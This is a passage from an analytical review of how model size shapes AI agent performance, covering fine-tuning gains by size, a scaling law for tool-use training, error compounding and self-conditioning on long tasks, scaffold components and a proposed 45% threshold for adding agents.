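Whether training repairs a reversal can be tested only if the untrained models score well above zero. *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (Szot, Abnar and colleagues, 2026) reports one such case. On the standard test set of AppWorld, the simulation of everyday apps, the untrained Qwen3.5 4B model beat the 9B model by 47.5% to 45.4%. After both had trained on the same synthetic tasks, the 9B model led by 83.3% to 81.0%. This is the expected change, but each lead amounts to about four of the 168 tasks. None of these studies retrained both models in a large reversal, such as Ministral's drop from 8B to 14B.

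### Whether small models gain more from training

Training might still help small models catch up with larger ones. The Klear team fine-tuned 8B and 32B Qwen3 models on the same kinds of agent data and saw "a more significant performance gain on the 8B models". They tested the models on τ-bench, where the agent serves a simulated shop or airline customer, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues.

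| Success rate, % | 8B before | 8B after | 32B before | 32B after | Gain from size, before | Gain from size, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench Retail | 35.7 | 54.8 | 40.0 | 59.8 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| τ-bench Airline | 12.0 | 32.0 | 20.0 | 37.5 | 8.0 | 5.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 8.0 | 38.2 | 23.0 | 55.2 | 15.0 | 17.0 |

The 8B model gained more percentage points than the 32B model only on the airline tasks. The 32B model gained slightly more on the other two tests, so its lead there grew. The team's claim holds when gains are measured as ratios. On SWE-bench, for example, training multiplied the 8B model's score by 4.8 and the 32B model's by 2.4, mostly because the 8B model started so low.

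The SWE-bench comparison may understate how much the large model gained from training. The "before" scores are supposed to come from models with thinking turned off, but *Klear-AgentForge* lists the 32B model's score in another table as 23.0% with thinking on and 18.8% with it off. If 18.8% is the right baseline, the larger model's advantage grew from 10.8 points before training to 17.0 after.

Experiments by Szot and colleagues provide better evidence that training helps smaller models catch up. Before training, the 27B model led the 4B model by 46.8 points on AppWorld's harder test set. After the longest training run, it led by 15.1. The lead also shrank on the three other benchmarks, from 22.8 points to 8.1, from 27.1 to 13.9 and from 19.7 to 16.8. Measured by relative reduction in failures, the lead shrank on three of the four benchmarks.

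In *WorkFactory*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found something similar for office work. They trained 4B, 27B and 35B models on the same 112,686 tasks and rated them in Elo points, which are calculated by comparing two models' work on the same task. The 4B model gained 714 points and the 27B model gained 637. This cut the 27B model's lead over the 4B model from 314 points to 237, and its expected win rate against that model from 86% to 80%. The 35B model, which uses only about 3B parameters per token, ranked between the other two before and after training.

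They also write that larger models benefit more from additional data, but their own figures suggest otherwise. Going from 30,000 to 110,000 tasks added 168 points for the 4B model, about 80 for the 35B and about 40 for the 27B. In OS-Wizard, however, the 4B model levelled off first. Whether small models stop improving sooner may depend on the tasks and the amount of data.

The gap may have narrowed partly because of the training method. Every student imitates the same teacher, and a model that can already do much of what the teacher does has less to learn from it. The larger models may also have learned more about tool use in their original training. The narrower gap is relevant to Belcak and colleagues' argument that developers can fine-tune a small model until it is good enough. Fine-tuning makes small models much better, but the large model is still ahead after the same training.

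### A scaling law for agent training

Szot and colleagues also tried to predict how much a model will gain from a given set of training tasks. They had a language model write 64 simulated apps, with more than 10,000 tools between them, and generate 458,752 tasks. They then trained 849 models on different selections of these tasks, starting from Qwen3.5 models with 2B, 4B, 9B and 27B parameters. Reinforcement learning on every selection would have taken too much compute, so they trained all the models to imitate successful runs by GLM-5.2.

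The formula they fitted is

P = σ(c₀ + c_A log₂(A·S·D)) × σ(b₀ + b_T log₂ T)^ν

P is a combined score on AppWorld and tasks from new simulated apps, scaled so that 0 is the model's own performance before training and 1 is the best performance of any trained model. A is the number of apps in the training data, T is the number of tasks per app, and S is the number of different starting databases for each task. D measures how much irrelevant data those databases contain. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1.

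The first factor is a ceiling, which rises as the training data becomes more varied. The second is how close the model gets to that ceiling, and it approaches 1 as the number of tasks per app grows. Adding more tasks for the same few apps eventually stops helping, because it doesn't raise the ceiling.

To test the formula, the researchers fitted it without the quarter of runs that used the most training compute, then predicted the results of those runs. Some of them used 16 times as much compute as any run in the fit. The average error was 0.0285 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.1706 for a formula based only on the total number of tasks.

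The number of parameters does not appear in the formula. Szot and colleagues fitted all five constants (c₀, c_A, b₀, b_T and ν) separately for each size. The first two give these ceilings for the least and most varied data:

| Model | Ceiling, least varied data (A·S·D = 8) | Ceiling, most varied data (A·S·D = 1,024) | Average error on held-out runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.004 |
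| 4B | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.051 |
| 9B | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.026 |
| 27B | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.028 |

The fitted ceiling rises with size at both levels of variety, but the step from 4B to 9B is small. With the most varied data it is only 0.02, which is less than the typical error of the fit. A ceiling of 0.87 means that a model can close 87% of the distance between its own starting point and the best result. Larger models generally start higher, so the gaps between the ceilings of different model sizes are wider in actual success rates than in the table.

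The larger models may also need fewer examples. With eight tasks per app, the formula puts the 27B model at 76% of its ceiling and the 4B model at 47%.

This is the most systematic evidence that size still matters after equal training, but it can't be used to predict how a 70B model would perform. Szot and colleagues extrapolate only to more training compute at sizes they had already tested. Predicting performance at a new size would require a rule for how the law's five constants change with parameter count, and four sizes are too few to establish one. They also caution that the law may not hold for other ways of generating data.

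### The same training data in two scaffolds

The measured gain from size can depend on the scaffold even after training. In *daVinci-Env*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) built OpenSWE, a collection of 45,320 software tasks with automatic tests. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 32B and 72B parameters on successful runs from a subset of these tasks, and compared OpenSWE with an older collection, SWE-rebench. They evaluated the models on SWE-bench Verified in two coding scaffolds, SWE-agent and OpenHands.

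| Training data | SWE-agent, 32B | SWE-agent, 72B | Gain from size | OpenHands, 32B | OpenHands, 72B | Gain from size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-rebench | 50.2 | 63.4 | 13.2 | 51.4 | 62.4 | 11.0 |
| OpenSWE | 62.4 | 66.0 | 3.6 | 59.8 | 65.0 | 5.2 |
| Both | 61.4 | 68.0 | 6.6 | 60.3 | 65.5 | 5.2 |

After training on OpenSWE data, moving from 32B to 72B adds 3.6 points in SWE-agent and 5.2 in OpenHands. The measured benefit of the larger model is almost 50% higher in OpenHands, but the difference between the two gains equals only eight of the 500 tasks, so it could be chance. With SWE-rebench data, the gain is larger in SWE-agent.

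The choice of training data has a much bigger effect. In SWE-agent, switching from SWE-rebench to OpenSWE adds 12.2 points to the 32B model and 2.6 to the 72B model, which cuts the larger model's lead by almost three quarters. The 72B model was already doing well with SWE-rebench. A small gain from size may therefore mean that the training data was good enough to bring the smaller model close to the larger one.

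Fu and colleagues conclude that larger models benefit more as training continues. In SWE-agent, the 72B model's lead grew slightly, from 3.1 points early in training to 3.6 later. In OpenHands, the lead was 5.2 points both early and late, although they cite this result as an example of a growing benefit.

### Equal data may not be equally suitable

Training every size on the same data removes one difference between the models, but the data may suit some sizes better than others. With the SWE-agent framework, adding SWE-rebench data to the OpenSWE training data raised the 72B model's score by 2 points and lowered the 32B model's by 1. Fu and colleagues suggest that smaller models handle a mixture of sources less well. These changes are small, and with the OpenHands framework both models improved slightly.

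The teacher also affects which tasks end up in the data. Fu and colleagues kept the tasks that their teacher, GLM-4.7, solved in one or two of four attempts. These tasks are moderately hard for GLM-4.7 but could be much too hard for a small student, which might have learned more from easier tasks or shorter solutions.

The choice of teacher model can matter as much as the size of the student. When Zeng and colleagues trained their 35B model on 30,000 tasks, it reached 1,483 Elo points by imitating GLM-5.3 and 1,248 by imitating a version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This 235-point gap is larger than the 190-point gap between their 4B and 35B models after full training. They tried the second teacher only on the 35B model, so a different teacher might be best for the 4B model.

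Two models of the same size can perform very differently after fine-tuning on the same data. When the Klear team fine-tuned an 8B model that had already learned to reason at length, its scores fell almost to zero on nearly every benchmark. It reasoned at such length before each tool call that it ran out of output space. If the large and small models in a family were trained differently before an experiment, the effect of that earlier training could be mistaken for an effect of size.

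Training from scratch avoids that problem, but larger models still don't always do better. *ZeroHero* (2026) describes tiny agents with 5, 10 and 50 million parameters that learned only from demonstrations of the tasks. In a household simulation where the agent has to ask about ambiguous instructions, they succeeded on 51.5%, 67.2% and 41.0% of tasks, so the largest did worst. The 10-million model had improved from 7.5% to 67.2% as the data grew, so the 50-million model may have needed more demonstrations. In Crafter, a survival game, all three earned between 8.6 and 8.8 of the 22 achievements. These agents are hundreds of times smaller than the language models in the other studies, and they had no general pretraining.

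A fairer test would compare models trained with the best data, teacher and settings for their size. It would also include several training runs of each model, because two runs on the same data can produce different results. With only two to four sizes per family, one unlucky run could create a reversal or hide one.

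## Experiments on long tasks

If errors compound, a larger model's slightly higher accuracy on each step should become a large lead on a long task. Ordinary agent benchmarks are a poor test of this because a larger model may also know more or plan better. Sinha and colleagues removed both advantages by giving every model the knowledge and the plan, so it only had to carry out the plan.

### Keeping a running total

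The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with an integer between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model receives one or more of the words, looks up their numbers, adds them to the running total and replies with the new total.

In a sample conversation with two words per turn, the first turn gives "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), so the correct reply is 57. The second gives "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), which brings the total to −39. For the second reply, the model has to find two numbers in the dictionary and its earlier answer in the conversation, then add all three. The main test was easier, with only one word per turn, but the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

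Sinha and colleagues ran each of seven models 100 times: Qwen3 with 4B, 8B, 14B and 32B parameters, and Google's Gemma 3 with 4B, 12B and 27B. All except the two 4B models were almost always right on the first turn, so a one-step test would have shown almost no benefit from using a model larger than 8B. But the larger models stayed accurate for many more turns, and horizon length rose with size. The gains didn't seem to shrink as the models grew, although Sinha and colleagues chose not to fit a scaling law because each family had at most four sizes.

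Even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If its error rate were constant, it would have to get at least 4.5% of turns wrong to produce this result. But its first turn was nearly perfect, so its error rate must have risen during the runs.

The models remained almost perfect over long conversations when they only had to look up a number or only had to add two numbers. When they received the numbers directly and had to keep a total, accuracy declined slowly. It fell much faster when they also had to look up the numbers. The models seem to have difficulty keeping track of the total while doing something else.

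Some of the difference between sizes may come from formatting. Small models more often gave answers in the wrong form, and Qwen3-8B tended to write out the whole sum instead of just the result. The overall rate of such failures was about 10%. Sinha and colleagues call this low, but in a test this long, random failures at that rate would by themselves cut the horizon to under seven turns. The failures therefore probably cluster in certain models and runs.

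### How errors lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately, counting it as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy by this measure still fell as the conversation went on, so wrong totals carried over from earlier turns don't fully explain the rising error rate.

Sinha and colleagues considered two explanations. Models might get worse as their input gets longer, whatever it contains. Or they might make more mistakes because their input contains their own earlier mistakes, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. To separate the two, the researchers rewrote the model's past answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The conversation's length stayed the same, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the errors.

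Even with a completely correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone does some harm. Larger models lost less accuracy, and three models with more than 200B parameters were almost perfect. But every model, including those three, did worse as the history contained more errors, so greater size did not eliminate self-conditioning.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that this follows from how language models learn. A model trained to predict the most likely continuation will tend to follow a series of wrong answers with another, and larger models are better at picking up patterns in their input. They also say that self-conditioning gets stronger with size, but that is harder to establish, because a model whose accuracy starts near 100% has more room to drop.

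*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested the same four Qwen3 sizes on a different task, again without reasoning. Each model processed 400 records one at a time. For each record, it had to add two numbers, increase a counter by one, and say whether the record's code had appeared before. From step 173 onwards, the chance of a first mistake about repeated codes was 1.3% per step for the 8B model, 0.16% for the 14B and 0.05% for the 32B. This is good evidence that size helps on long tasks whose steps are all easy, though it comes from one invented task and from models compressed to about four bits per parameter.

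The largest model (32B) was also oddly inconsistent across runs. It made an error of some kind within the first 25 steps in 5 of its 20 runs and completed all 400 steps without any error in 6, so its average horizon would describe neither group well.

Serval's results also suggest that self-conditioning isn't the only cause of late mistakes. The 8B model made mistakes about repeated codes more often late in its runs, even when all its earlier output was correct. There were only five such late mistakes on each of the two computers used, so the evidence is tentative.

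*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* also found rising error rates, in a much larger collection of agent runs. Average accuracy per step on long tasks fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 44% in the last third. Accuracy rose with model size, but its correlation with the logarithm of the parameter count was only 0.36, so size accounted for about 13% of the variation in accuracy.

To look for self-conditioning in realistic agents, Sinha and colleagues read another team's notes on failed runs. They judged that the failures resembled self-conditioning in about 20% of cases on GAIA, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation. One shopping agent, for example, kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. An agent can repeat a mistake because the earlier one is in its history, or because it never had the ability to avoid it. A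 reader can't tell which from the record of a run, so the rewritten histories are stronger evidence.

### Reasoning helped, and voting barely did

When Sinha and colleagues turned on Qwen3's thinking mode, self-conditioning disappeared. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce correct answers rather than likely continuations. Or they may have ignored the past errors, since the scaffold deleted their reasoning after each turn and their new reasoning didn't refer to their old answers.

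Gemma 3 models without this training still did worse after a history of errors, even when asked to think step by step. Telling models to check their previous total at every turn helped Gemma at first, but the checks filled up its input and accuracy then collapsed. Having the scaffold show the model only the most recent turns was simpler and worked better. This suits a running total, because the latest total contains everything the model needs from the past. The same fix would fail on a task where a detail from turn 3 matters at turn 90.

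Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3, with 670B parameters, couldn't reliably add even four numbers from the dictionary without writing out intermediate steps. Its reasoning version, R1, managed more than 100. No increase in model size in these experiments had nearly as large an effect. OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 2,176 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432, but their sizes aren't public.

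With reasoning turned on and ten words per turn, horizon length again increased with model size in both families. *R-Horizon* (2025), which chains problems so that each depends on the one before, likewise found that a 32B reasoning model could sustain longer stretches of reasoning than a 7B one.

Reasoning may protect a model from errors in its earlier answers, but it doesn't necessarily stop errors from spreading within the reasoning itself. In *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), an error at one reasoning step made an error at the next more likely.

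Sinha and colleagues wondered whether larger models are more reliable because they contain redundant circuits that average out each other's errors. If so, averaging over many answers from a smaller model might have a similar effect. At each turn, they sampled enough answers from Gemma 3 12B to match the number of tokens that step-by-step reasoning would have used, then chose the most common answer. Accuracy improved only slightly and did not reach that of a larger model.

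This appears to conflict with MAKER, which used voting to complete a million moves of the Towers of Hanoi. The likely reason for the difference is that MAKER gave every call a fresh input for a single move, while all the samples in the running-sum test shared one long conversation. That conversation included any earlier mistakes, so the samples probably tended to be wrong at the same time.

In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), a model computed MD5, a standard digital fingerprint, through 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier ones. Voting could remove arithmetic slips, but most failures came from the model losing track of the state, for example by dropping or repeating a step. The model kept skipping a step at the same point, and more votes don't help against an error that it makes every time.

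### Tasks that take people up to an hour

*Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, measures the difficulty of real tasks by how long expert annotators needed to complete them. The researchers sorted 753 search and coding tasks into five groups, from under six seconds to as much as an hour, and ran the four Qwen3 sizes on them in the same scaffold.

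On the easiest tasks, the 4B model's success rate was about 90% of the 32B model's. On the hardest it was about 21%. Turning the researchers' percentages back into numbers of tasks gives a more mixed picture:

| Tasks, by human time | Solved by 4B | Solved by 32B | 4B's score as a share of 32B's | 32B's lead in points | Reduction in failures with 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, up to 6 seconds | 61 of 80 | 70 of 80 | 87% | 11.3 | 47% |
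| Search, 12.5 to 60 minutes | 1 of 32 | 4 of 32 | 25% | 9.4 | 10% |
| Coding, up to 6 seconds | 70 of 80 | 76 of 80 | 92% | 7.5 | 60% |
| Coding, 12.5 to 60 minutes | 3 of 79 | 18 of 79 | 17% | 19.0 | 20% |

The coding result is well supported. The larger model's lead grows from 7.5 to 19 points, and a difference of 18 tasks to 3 is very unlikely to be due to chance. On search, the lead in points is slightly smaller for the hardest tasks than for the easiest, and the 25% ratio comes from only one success against four. The larger model's advantage shrinks in both domains when measured by failures, because both models fail at most of the hardest tasks.

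Human time also isn't the same as the number of steps. A question that takes an expert 40 minutes may need many steps or a few very hard ones, so these results don't show that compounding errors caused the gap. The kinds of task also change with difficulty. The researchers added multiple-choice questions to fill out the easy end of the coding set, and a weak model can sometimes guess the answers.

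Their own system still uses small models, choosing among four agents by auction. Each agent submits a short plan for the task, all four models grade the plans, and the scaffold assigns the task to the agent with the best balance of expected quality and cost. Agents cheaper than the provisional winner can revise their plans after seeing winning and losing plans from similar past tasks. The auction beat the 32B model working alone by 3.5 points on search and 2.7 on coding, while moving 65% of the search work and 40% of the coding work to smaller models.

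The auction could win only because small agents sometimes succeed where the largest fails. The 32B model was more likely to answer from memory instead of using a tool, to overcomplicate an easy problem, or to skip a check. It was still the best single agent on average, and without its memory of past plans, the auction relied heavily on the 32B model for the hardest coding tasks. The best size may therefore vary by task even when the larger model is better overall.

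### When a run's length depends on the model

The results in *Fara-1.5* seem quite different. Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5 models with 4B, 9B and 27B parameters on the same data to operate a web browser from screenshots. When they plotted success against the number of steps in a run, the curves for the three sizes were nearly the same over most of the range. The larger models did better only in the longest runs.

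It would be easy to conclude that size hardly matters until a task gets very long. But the overall scores contradict that:

| Success rate, % | 4B | 9B | 27B | Gain from 4B to 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 80.8 | 86.6 | 89.3 | 8.5 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 57.3 | 63.4 | 72.3 | 15.0 |
| WebTailBench v1.5 | 27.4 | 32.3 | 40.2 | 12.8 |

The curves can match while the scores differ because the length of a run depends partly on how well it went. For example, 100 tasks might each take 20 steps when all goes well, while an agent that gets lost continues until it reaches a 100-step limit. If a small model solves 60 of the tasks and a large one solves 90, both models succeed on every 20-step run and fail on every 100-step run. Their success rates at each length are therefore identical, and the large model scores higher only because 90 of its runs are short, compared with 60 for the small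 model.

The data from Awadallah and colleagues fit this account. Failed runs clustered at the 100-step limit, especially for the smaller models. On tasks that all three models solved, their successful runs were about equally long. Harder tasks also took more steps, so long runs include both difficult tasks and easy ones that went wrong. In their study of failed multi-agent runs, Wang and colleagues distinguish the length a task requires from the actual length of a run, and note that repeated failures can turn a task that needs twenty operations into a run of eighty.

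The same problem affects the longest runs, the one part of the curve where size did seem to matter. A small model's longest runs may include many ordinary tasks on which it got stuck, while a large model's may be mostly tasks that need that many steps. This difference could explain some of the larger models' lead.

Experimenters can avoid the problem by setting the length themselves, as Sinha and colleagues did. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) does so with more realistic tasks. As the researchers lengthened a set of tasks in simulated physical environments, GPT-5 mini's success rate fell from 93% to 7% and Claude 4 Sonnet's from 96% to 4%. These drops show how much required length matters, but they can't show the effect of parameter count because the experiment didn't compare several sizes of one model.

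Grouping the Fara results by benchmark instead of by run length also avoids this problem, since every model faces the same tasks. The 27B model's success rate is 1.1 times the 4B model's on WebVoyager, the easiest of the three benchmarks, and 1.5 times on WebTailBench, the hardest. But it fails 44% less often than the 4B model on WebVoyager and only 18% less often on WebTailBench. The search and coding tasks in the auction study show the same pattern. As tasks get harder, the ratio of success rates rises, but the larger model prevents a smaller share of the smaller model's failures.

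### Which lengths favour a larger model

When errors compound, a larger model's lead in percentage points is greatest on tasks that are too long for the small model but not for the large one. For Qwen3-32B, the hour-long coding tasks are closer to that range than the hour-long search tasks. It solved only 4 of the 32 search tasks, so its lead on them couldn't have exceeded 12.5 percentage points.

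This range depends on much more than parameter count. For Qwen3 models that had to answer without reasoning, it was around a dozen additions, and reasoning moved it to much longer tasks. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared ten models in one ReAct scaffold on tasks of increasing duration. GLM-4.5 Air scored best on short tasks, but its score fell steeply on long ones, while three other models still completed at least 79% of the longest tasks. The models came from different developers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size, but it shows that the best model on short tasks can be the wrong choice for long ones.

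Training on long tasks may also shift the range. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) reports that a 35B agent trained on long runs in fields such as search and engineering matches models with a trillion parameters. But those larger models were trained differently, and the same long runs might improve a larger model just as much.

The running-sum experiment shows that larger models can be more reliable over many steps even when they need no extra knowledge or better plan. Breaking a task into simple pieces may therefore not be enough to make model size irrelevant, because a larger model can still do better when the same model has to carry results from piece to piece.

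The experiment can't show how much a larger model would help a working agent. It tested models from only two families, with at most 32B parameters, and most of the comparison used them without reasoning, which few developers would now choose for long tasks. The scoring treated any error as final, whereas a real agent can sometimes notice a failed test and fix its code. Real tasks also offer many possible actions and often more than one acceptable plan. Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

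Even "necessary" may be too strong, because a scaffold can do some of the bookkeeping. One line of code would keep the total without error. In Serval's experiments, the 8B model lost count in 15 of 20 runs when irrelevant text came before each message, but in none when the scaffold also supplied the correct count each time. Such help could greatly benefit a small model wherever the state is a number or a list. But an agent halfway through repairing a large program also has to keep track of what it has ruled out and why, which is much harder for a scaffold to store and return in a line of text.

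## Adding components and adding agents

A scaffold that keeps the count reduces the model's work, but many other additions give the model more to do, such as writing a plan, keeping notes, reviewing its last step or handling messages from other agents. If large models use these additions better than small ones, a scaffold with more of them will increase the gain from using a larger model.

### Five components in every combination

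Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, built scaffolds from five components, each a short block of text in the prompt. The planning block has the model consider, before each action, what it still needs to find out. The tool block defines ReAct's commands for searching, looking up a phrase and submitting an answer. The memory block has the model record confirmed facts, the structured reasoning block sets a format for each step, and the reflection block has the model review each result. Liu tested all 32 combinations of present and absent components. Most earlier studies removed one component at a time, which can't show how components affect each other.

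In the main test, Llama 3.1 8B had up to four steps to answer each of 100 HotpotQA questions. The score, called F1, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the words of an answer match the correct one. Liu repeated the most important combinations with ten random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices in a run). These are some of the averages:

| Scaffold | Average score, 8B model |
|---|---|
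| Tools alone | 0.233 |
| Tools and memory | 0.227 |
| Tools and planning | 0.222 |
| Tools, structured reasoning and reflection | 0.220 |
| Tools and structured reasoning | 0.215 |
| Tools and reflection | 0.193 |
| All five | 0.177 |

The full scaffold scored 24% lower than tools alone overall, and it scored lower on eight of the ten seeds (p = 0.023). The drops from adding only memory, planning or structured reasoning were small enough to be due to chance, but the drop from adding reflection was not.

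The best combination of components depends on the task. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the same model did best with tools, structured reasoning and reflection, getting 43% right, compared with 22% with tools alone and 24% with all five components. Planning lowered scores on average on both tests, much as planning prompts hurt small models in AgentFloor. Liu measured this with Shapley values, which average a component's effect on the score over every order in which the five could be added. Planning's value was −0.029 on HotpotQA and −0.057 on GSM8K.

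It is unclear why the components interfere. Liu argues that the cause is their content rather than their length, because prompts padded with meaningless text scored far lower, at about 0.03. But prompts without the tool block scored about the same, so the padding seems to have replaced the tools. A fairer control would have kept the tools and added padding. The 8B model may also have run out of output tokens, since each step allowed only 256, and a plan, a list of facts and a reflection can easily use those up before the model gets to its next action.

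### The same components at 70B

Liu also ran all 32 combinations on Llama 3.1 70B. The 8B scores in this comparison come from a single seed, so they differ from the averages above.

| Scaffold | 8B | 70B | Gain from size |
|---|---|---|---|
| No components | 0.047 | 0.101 | 0.054 |
| Tools alone | 0.284 | 0.369 | 0.085 |
| Tools and reflection | 0.212 | 0.441 | 0.229 |
| Tools, structured reasoning and reflection | 0.271 | 0.441 | 0.170 |
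| All five | 0.210 | 0.372 | 0.162 |

Adding reflection to tools lowers the 8B model's score by 0.072 and raises the 70B model's by 0.072, so the gap between them widens by 0.144. With all five components, the 70B model scores roughly the same as with tools alone, but the gap is still wider because the 8B model scores 0.074 lower. Returns to size can therefore steepen because a richer scaffold helps the large model, or only because it hurts the small one.

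The ratio between the models' scores also rises when components are added to tools. The 70B model scores 1.3 times as high as the 8B model with tools alone, 2.1 times as high with tools and reflection, and 1.8 times as high with all components. The gain from size is at least 0.162 in all 15 combinations that add other components to tools.

However, those 15 comparisons share one baseline, the 8B model's score with tools alone. On this seed that score was a lucky 0.284, well above its ten-seed average of 0.233. Using the averages for the 8B model, the gain from size is 0.136 with tools alone, 0.248 with tools and reflection, and 0.195 with everything. Adding components to tools still increases the gain from size, but by less than when the 8B model's scores come from this seed alone.

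Liu ran the 70B model on only one seed, so we don't know how much its scores vary between seeds. If they vary as much as the 8B model's do, the standard error is about 0.07 for the extra gain of 0.144 from reflection and about 0.09 for the extra 0.077 from the full scaffold. The 70B model was also quantised to four bits per parameter, which may have changed how it handled the longer prompts. Two sizes are too few to show the shape of any trend with model size. The row with no components is a poor baseline because the command for submitting an answer is part of the tool block.

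Qwen2.5's 7B model led its 3B model by 0.007 with tools alone and by 0.057 with all five components, again on one seed. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, whose size isn't public, scored 0.396 with tools alone and 0.398 with all five. A model that already handles the task well may neither need the extra instructions nor be confused by them.

Liu puts more weight on the finding that in every setting, some smaller set of components did at least as well as all five. This is almost inevitable, because it compares the highest of many noisy scores with the single score for the full set. At 70B, the best combination's lead over the full scaffold was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). The ten-seed result for the 8B model is much stronger evidence.

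### The 45% rule for adding agents

Adding an agent changes a system more than adding a block of text does, because each agent makes its own calls to the model and usually passes on only part of what it has found. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) argues that adding agents helps when a single agent is weak and stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks.

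They first tested 180 configurations, combining nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with five architectures and four benchmarks. A revision added two benchmarks and brought the total to 260. The baseline architecture is a single agent. In an independent system, several agents work separately and the scaffold joins their outputs. A centralised system has an orchestrator that assigns and checks the work, a decentralised one has the agents debate, and a hybrid combines an orchestrator with messages between agents. All five architectures had the same tools and an average budget of about 4,800 reasoning tokens per task, so a team used tokens on messages that a single agent could have used on the problem.

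The results varied widely with the task. In financial analysis, a single agent scored 34.9% and a centralised team 63.1%, a relative improvement of 80.8%. One agent in the team could examine news and regulation while another examined a company's filings and a third its operations, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. In PlanCraft, a set of crafting tasks from the game Minecraft, every kind of team scored below the single agent's 56.8%. The hybrid team scored 34.6%, a relative loss of 39%, and the independent team scored 17.0%, a relative loss of 70%.

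A single agent in PlanCraft could make a wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving six blocks into the grid and crafting. A centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and a third to craft. Only the crafting job was necessary. Each step depended on the one before, so the agents could not work in parallel, and their messages used up the budget.

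### Where the 45% comes from

Kim and colleagues derived the threshold from a regression, a formula that predicts a configuration's performance from its model, task and architecture. The part that matters is

performance = … + 0.250b + 0.040a − 0.236ab + …

where b is the single agent's score with the same model and task, and a is the logarithm of one plus the number of agents. Both are standardised, so 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The two terms that contain a add up to a(0.040 − 0.236b). Adding agents therefore raises predicted performance as long as b is below 0.040 / 0.236, or 0.17. Kim and colleagues convert this to a single-agent success rate of about 45%. That looks slightly low, since their single agents already average about 46% and the threshold lies above the average.

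The threshold estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the coefficient 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the other coefficient were exactly right, values within that interval could put the threshold anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it.

The full formula explains about 37% of the variance in performance on configurations left out of the fit (cross-validated R² of 0.373). The original version of *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, with 180 configurations, reported 0.513. A formula with only the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the terms that produce the threshold add little predictive power.

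The 260 configurations also come from only six benchmarks. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the interaction between the single agent's score and the number of agents was no longer statistically significant. The single agent's score on its own remained significant, but that mostly reflects how hard the task is. It shows that teams do better on tasks where one agent does well, not that adding agents helps less on those tasks.

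The best support for the rule comes from a direct check on software and command-line tasks, where it correctly predicted whether the best of the four team architectures would beat a single agent in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. However, each combination had only 20 tasks, so each success rate is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way, and the data used to fit the revised regression included these two benchmarks. In the 2026 journal version, Kim and colleagues call the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

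### What the rule implies for model size

The rule describes the gain from adding agents to a given model and doesn't directly cover the gain from more parameters. The companies don't publish the sizes of the nine models, and Kim and colleagues ranked them by an index of benchmark scores instead.

The two kinds of return are linked, however, because teamwork narrows the gap between a small model and a large one when it helps the small one more. Suppose the small model succeeds on 30% of tasks alone and the large one on 60%. If working in a team adds 6 points to the small model's score and takes 3 from the large one's, the large model's lead falls from 30 points to 21. So if larger models are stronger alone, the 45% rule implies that teamwork reduces the benefit of using a larger model.

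For a reversal, the benefit of a team would have to fall by more than one point for every extra point the model scores alone. The rule doesn't imply a decline that steep, and in Kim and colleagues' experiments, average performance improved with model capability in all five architectures.

A smaller experiment is consistent with the idea that weaker models benefit more from adding agents. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while decentralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer.

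It is less clear which members of a team should be strong. On BrowseComp-Plus, a web research benchmark, Kim and colleagues found that centralised teams did better with strong sub-agents and a weak orchestrator than the reverse. On GAIA, Żywot and colleagues found that larger sub-agents added little once the orchestrator planned well. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so neither result reliably shows whether a developer should use a larger model for the orchestrator or for the sub-agents.

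### A test with customers

In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (October 2026), Yang and Shi tested the 45% rule on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench with airline, retail and telecom support tasks. A language model plays the customer, and the agent must follow the company's written policy. Yang and Shi compared a single agent with a team of three built from the same model. In the team, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a second agent read and changed the database, and a third advised on policy.

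Thirteen combinations of model and domain passed the basic technical checks. The single agent did better than the team in twelve and roughly tied in the other, so the team had no clear advantage at any level of capability tested. The rule predicts that a team helps when a single agent scores below 45%, but in the two combinations clearly below that threshold, the team lost by 13 and 22 points.

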